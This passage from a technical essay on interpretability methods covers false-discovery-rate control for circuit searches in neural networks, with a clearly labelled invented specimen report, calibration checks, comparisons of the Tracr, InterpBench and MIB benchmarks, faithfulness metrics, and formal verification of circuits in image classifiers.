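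The first step matters because the same explanation can do well under one declaration and badly under another. *Certified Interventional Fidelity* tested a digit-reading network with half the units in one layer removed, measuring how often the reduced network agreed with the original when both received the same swaps of activations between images. They agreed 99% of the time when each remaining unit had a 10% chance of being swapped, and 69% when the chance was 50%. A researcher can still declare whichever version favours their explanation. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* accepts this, but argues that readers can then see the choice and treat it as an assumption.

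The second step is harder for an open-ended search, because e-BH's thresholds depend on the number of hypotheses. The simplest solution is to set a maximum in advance, say 1,000, and assign an e-value of zero to each unused place. If the search then tests only 200 hypotheses, every threshold is five times as high as it would be for a list of 200.

Madras and colleagues developed DISCO, a method that avoids this loss by using the number of hypotheses actually tested. This is normally invalid because a search could stop adding hypotheses right after a lucky result. In DISCO, the part of the program that picks the next hypothesis receives only the preset range that each e-value falls in. DISCO also freezes a hypothesis once its e-value reaches a preset maximum or it has had a preset number of rounds. Averaged across the team's tasks, DISCO made more true discoveries than the other methods with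 the same 10% guarantee. But its proof requires p-values whose distribution under the null hypothesis is known. A betting test that assumes only limits for the scores doesn't provide these, so a circuit search that uses such tests still needs a maximum number of hypotheses.

### A specimen report

All numbers in this example are invented.

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Claim | Patching the head lowers the logit difference by more than 0.05 on average, with the rest of GPT-2 small intact |
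| Prompts | Indirect-object sentences, each from a template drawn at random from a list of 200 |
| Corruption | A random third name replaces the repeated name |
| Score | Drop in logit difference, clipped to between −1 and 1 |
| Hypotheses | 432, for 144 heads in up to three searches (maximum set in advance) |
| Stopping rule | Stop after 100 prompts without a change in the selected list, or after 600 prompts |
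| Failed searches | Two, with other corruptions and 600 new prompts each; one selected no heads and the other three |
| Reported search | Stopped after 410 new prompts and selected 14 heads |
| Error rate | FDR of at most 10%; smallest e-value 320, threshold 309 |
| Confirmation | 12 of 14 heads passed in the frozen circuit on 300 new prompts, with a family-wise error rate of 5% |
| Calibration | 400 runs with known effects; observed FDR 4% (standard error 0.5 points); found 11 of 15 real heads on average |
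| Cost | 236,040 patched runs for the searches and confirmation |

The threshold of 309 is 432/(0.1 × 14), where 432 is the number of hypotheses in all three searches. Because all of them are included, the 10% limit holds even though the researcher chose which search to report after seeing the results. If the researcher had included only the 144 hypotheses of the third search, the threshold would have been 103, and the 10% limit would not have been guaranteed after that choice.

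The two heads that failed confirmation may still be real, because the test can miss redundant heads and small effects.

### How many runs a calibration check needs

To check the stated rate, a researcher repeatedly runs the whole pipeline, including its stopping rule and any choice between settings, on a network where they know which components have an effect above δ. The average false discovery proportion over these runs is the observed FDR.

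If the false discovery proportion varies between runs with a standard deviation of 0.2, the average over 100 runs has a standard error of 0.2/√100 = 0.02. With a target of 10%, an observed FDR of 12% could easily be chance, while 16% would be strong evidence that the pipeline exceeds its target. Detecting an excess of one percentage point at two standard errors takes 1,600 runs. On a network with no real components, the proportion is always 0 or 1, so at an FDR of 10% the standard deviation is 0.3 and the standard error over 100 runs is 0.03.

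An observed FDR below the target doesn't indicate a fault, because the guarantee is an upper limit. But a pipeline that never selects anything has an FDR of zero, so the researcher should also report how many real components the pipeline finds. They have to avoid stopping the check when the rate looks good. They can either fix the number of runs in advance or use a confidence sequence, which works here because the false discovery proportion always lies between 0 and 1.

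### Networks with a known circuit

#### Tracr

*Tracr* (Lindner, Kramár and colleagues, 2023) presents the compiler that produced two of the circuits in Shi and colleagues' tests. It translates each operation in a program into an attention head or an MLP. In the network that computes the fraction of "x" tokens, for example, an MLP marks every "x" and an attention head then averages the marks. Layers must alternate between attention and MLPs, starting with attention, so the network's first and last layers do nothing. Vocabulary and input length are limited, so with a small enough program a researcher can run every possible input and calculate each component's mean effect exactly.

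Compiled networks are good for finding programming errors, such as a mix-up between clean and corrupted prompts. They are poor tests of the statistics, because patching an idle layer changes nothing on any prompt. Without noise to make the layer look important, even a pipeline that checked the data 100 times without any correction would not select it. Most of a compiled network's weights are also zero, unlike those of a trained network.

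#### InterpBench

For *InterpBench*, Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues (2024) trained 86 small transformers to follow known circuits. Of these, 85 implement Tracr programs and one performs a simplified version of the indirect-object task. During training, they patched a component of the network, made the matching change in the program, and penalised any difference between the two outputs. They also patched components outside the intended circuit and penalised any change in the network's output. Without this second penalty, components outside the circuit still affected the answer.

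The networks based on Tracr programs have up to four heads per layer, usually more than the program needs, so each network can contain planted heads that should be irrelevant. A search that selects one of these heads has made an identifiable mistake. The networks' weights also look much more like those of ordinary trained networks.

The planted heads are irrelevant only under the kind of patching used in training, which takes values from other inputs. When Gupta and colleagues set activations to zero instead, some components outside the circuit affected the output. *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?* also explains that copying the listed true edges can leave out contributions that the original networks rely on, so it keeps every outgoing edge of each component in the circuit.

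Training can also distort comparisons between search methods. On 16 of the networks, ACDC separated true from false edges significantly better than plain EAP, but not significantly better than EAP-IG. EAP may have done poorly because the networks had very small gradients, possibly as a result of how the team trained them. Its error rate might therefore be higher on these networks than on an ordinary language model. Methods that use exact patching might instead have a lower error rate on these networks, because training has made the idle heads unusually quiet.

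#### MIB

Only one of the five models in the MIB benchmark has a known circuit, an InterpBench-style network for the indirect-object task. Mueller and colleagues score methods on it by AUROC, the probability that a method ranks a randomly chosen circuit edge above a randomly chosen edge outside the circuit. A perfect method scores 1, and random ranking scores about 0.5. The best method, a version of EAP-IG, scored 0.81. Exact patching of each edge scored 0.28, lower than their random control, which scored 0.44.

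Mueller and colleagues offer two possible reasons. They ran exact patching on fewer examples because it is slow, and patching edges one at a time may not predict what happens when many change together. The second reason matters for any pipeline that tests individual mean effects, because an edge can belong to the intended circuit without having a large effect of its own. A calibration check should therefore compare the selected edges with both their true mean effects and the list of circuit edges. The statistics have failed if there are too many errors against the true effects, whereas errors only against the list mean that the test measures something other than circuit membership.

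Gupta and colleagues argue that methods that fail on their small networks will not give faithful results on advanced language models. MIB's results for exact patching are evidence against this. On the indirect-object task in GPT-2 small, exact patching scored best of all the methods on how closely its circuits' faithfulness matched the full model's across circuit sizes.

A high AUROC also doesn't imply a low FDR. Suppose 20 of 1,000 edges are real, the scores of real and false edges are normally distributed with equal spread, and the AUROC is 0.81. A cutoff that keeps ten of the real edges would also keep about 105 false ones.

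For its other models, MIB measures faithfulness and cannot count false edges. It does have a private test set, which for the indirect-object task contains names and objects absent from the public data. Researchers upload their circuits without seeing the test prompts, so it is harder to tune a circuit to them.

### Tests on ordinary models

Comparing a trained network with randomised ones tests claims about learning, but it can't check an FDR, because patching a head in a random network can still shift the logits by more than δ on average. Selecting that head is then correct by the definition used here.

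A trained model can provide noisy components with no average effect. The researcher records the effect of patching each head on many prompts, then flips a coin for each prompt and, if it lands tails, reverses the sign of every head's effect on that prompt. Every head now has a true mean of zero but keeps its original spread and most of its relationship to the other heads. If the researcher then adds δ to every score, the means sit exactly at the threshold, where false discoveries are most likely. With a target FDR of 10%, a search over these heads should return none of them in at least 90% of runs. An uncorrected pipeline that repeatedly checks its results would probably fail this test, although it would pass on a Tracr network.

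The researcher can check the pipeline with real heads in the same way. They patch every head in GPT-2 small on, say, 10,000 prompts, store the scores, and treat those prompts as the entire population, so they know each head's true mean effect exactly. Each calibration run then draws prompts at random from this pool, with replacement, and looks up their scores. He and colleagues used their full set of prompt pairs similarly, and *Certified Interventional Fidelity* took the average of 100,000 draws as the true value in its coverage test.

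This is the most realistic test of the sampling error, because the noise comes from the model under study. It doesn't show that the 10,000 prompts represent ordinary language, or that a large mean effect reveals a mechanism. It also doesn't work directly for ACDC, because the stored effects apply only to the intact network.

### What the protocol costs

The invented search above needs about 236,000 patched runs, roughly 7% as many as an ACDC search over every edge of GPT-2 small with 100 prompts. Building the pool for the calibration check takes another 144 × 10,000 = 1.44 million patched runs, after which each calibration run requires only arithmetic. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* states that several controls, such as shuffled labels or a random rotation of one layer's activations, need at most one forward pass.

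Compute time is a bigger problem for edges in larger models. Mueller and colleagues found exact patching of every edge too slow for several of the models they studied. A pipeline for such a model would have to screen the edges with gradients first, which could discard some that belong to the circuit.

Error control also reduces the number of real components a search finds, and this could harm exploratory work, whose purpose is to generate ideas. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* states that its framework is not meant for such work. The protocol doesn't have to restrict it either, because a researcher can explore freely on one set of prompts and apply the rules only when testing a claim on new ones. Psychologists adopted a similar separation, called preregistration, after many of their findings failed to replicate. Researchers publish their analysis plan before they collect the data.

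Exploratory results can also have an error rate, but with a more lenient target. A list of 40 heads with an FDR of 50% would contain about 20 real ones, while a list of 12 with an FDR of 10% would contain about 11. The longer list is more useful to someone who plans to retest every head, and the shorter one to someone who wants to rely on the result. Madras and colleagues say that existing behaviour-search methods have high FDRs, which they consider unacceptable where reliability is essential, but they think the methods may still be valuable.

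### Precise answers to the wrong question

Calibration cannot fix a badly chosen score. *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?* tested this by editing published circuits at random, without changing their size, and comparing pairs of the results. Faithfulness misranked a pair if the circuit with the better faithfulness score was worse at reproducing the model's answers on new prompts. For Greater-Than circuits, it misranked 4.4% of pairs when the removed parts took values from other prompts and 53.4% when they were set to zero. In the pairs misranked with zeros, the circuit with the better score agreed with the model 26 percentage points less often on average.

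One cause is that patching everything outside a circuit changes the circuit's inputs. A circuit can score well because it handles these unusual inputs. When the researchers restored selected signals from the intact model, the ranking reversed in 96 of 100 persistent cases.

The protocol shows which score was chosen but can't ensure that the choice is good. *Certified Interventional Fidelity* acknowledges the same limit for its own intervals. Reporting several scores helps, and it can take little extra compute because one patched run can supply the KL divergence, the logit difference and the model's answer. In *CircuitKIT* (2026), a software toolkit for circuit research, three versions of EAP found indirect-object circuits in GPT-2 small with a perfect score for recovery by patching. With everything outside the circuit set to zero, their scores were 0.88, 0.70 and 0.22. A narrow interval around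 the patching score would not have shown this difference.

The researcher has to name all the scores in advance. If a component can enter the circuit by passing on any one of three scores, the search has three times as many hypotheses, and e-BH has to count them all.

### Proofs that cover a whole region of inputs

Formal verification can rule out errors within a region of inputs without sampling it. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (Hadad, Katz and Bassan, February 2026) applies it to circuits in image classifiers. The method joins a copy of the circuit to the full network so that both receive the same image. A program called a verifier then tries to prove that the two outputs differ by no more than a set tolerance for every image within a small distance of a given image.

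They compared this with a search that checked the tolerance only on sampled images. The table shows how often the resulting circuits stayed within the tolerance across the whole region, and how long a search took on average.

| Images | Sampling: circuits that hold | Sampling: time | Verification: circuits that hold | Verification: time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyday objects (CIFAR-10) | 46.5% | 0.23 s | 100% | 2,971 s |
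| Handwritten digits (MNIST) | 19.2% | 0.31 s | 100% | 612 s |
| Traffic signs (GTSRB) | 27.6% | 0.11 s | 100% | 991 s |
| Aircraft taxiing (TaxiNet) | 9.5% | 0.01 s | 100% | 180 s |

The verified circuits were only slightly larger, averaging 19.2 components instead of 16.5 for everyday objects. A second version of the method covers a range of replacement values for the parts outside the circuit, so the result does not depend on one particular corruption within that range.

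Hadad and colleagues also prove results about unnecessary components. A search can keep removing components until removing any one more would break the guarantee, but two of the remaining components might still be removable together. Under stricter conditions on the inputs and replacement values, one pass through the network is enough to ensure that no group of remaining components, of any size, can be removed without breaking the guarantee.

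A component is "necessary" here if removing it breaks the tolerance for even one image in the region. This differs from having a mean effect above δ, since a necessary component's mean effect could be tiny. Verifiers also often use approximate bounds, so a component may stay in the circuit because the verifier could not prove that removing it was safe.

The main limitation is scale. Hadad and colleagues tested small vision networks and acknowledge that current verifiers can't handle the most advanced models. Language adds another difficulty, because a small change to the numbers that represent "Mary" doesn't produce another name. A proof that covers small changes to one sentence's numbers would therefore not cover the other sentences in the indirect-object task.

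A claim about images in general still needs statistics, because each proof covers only the neighbourhood of particular images. The verifier could try to certify the circuit for each new image drawn at random, scoring 1 if it succeeds and 0 if it fails. A betting test could then put a lower limit on the share of all such images for which the verifier would certify the circuit, and the researcher could stop as soon as that limit was high enough.
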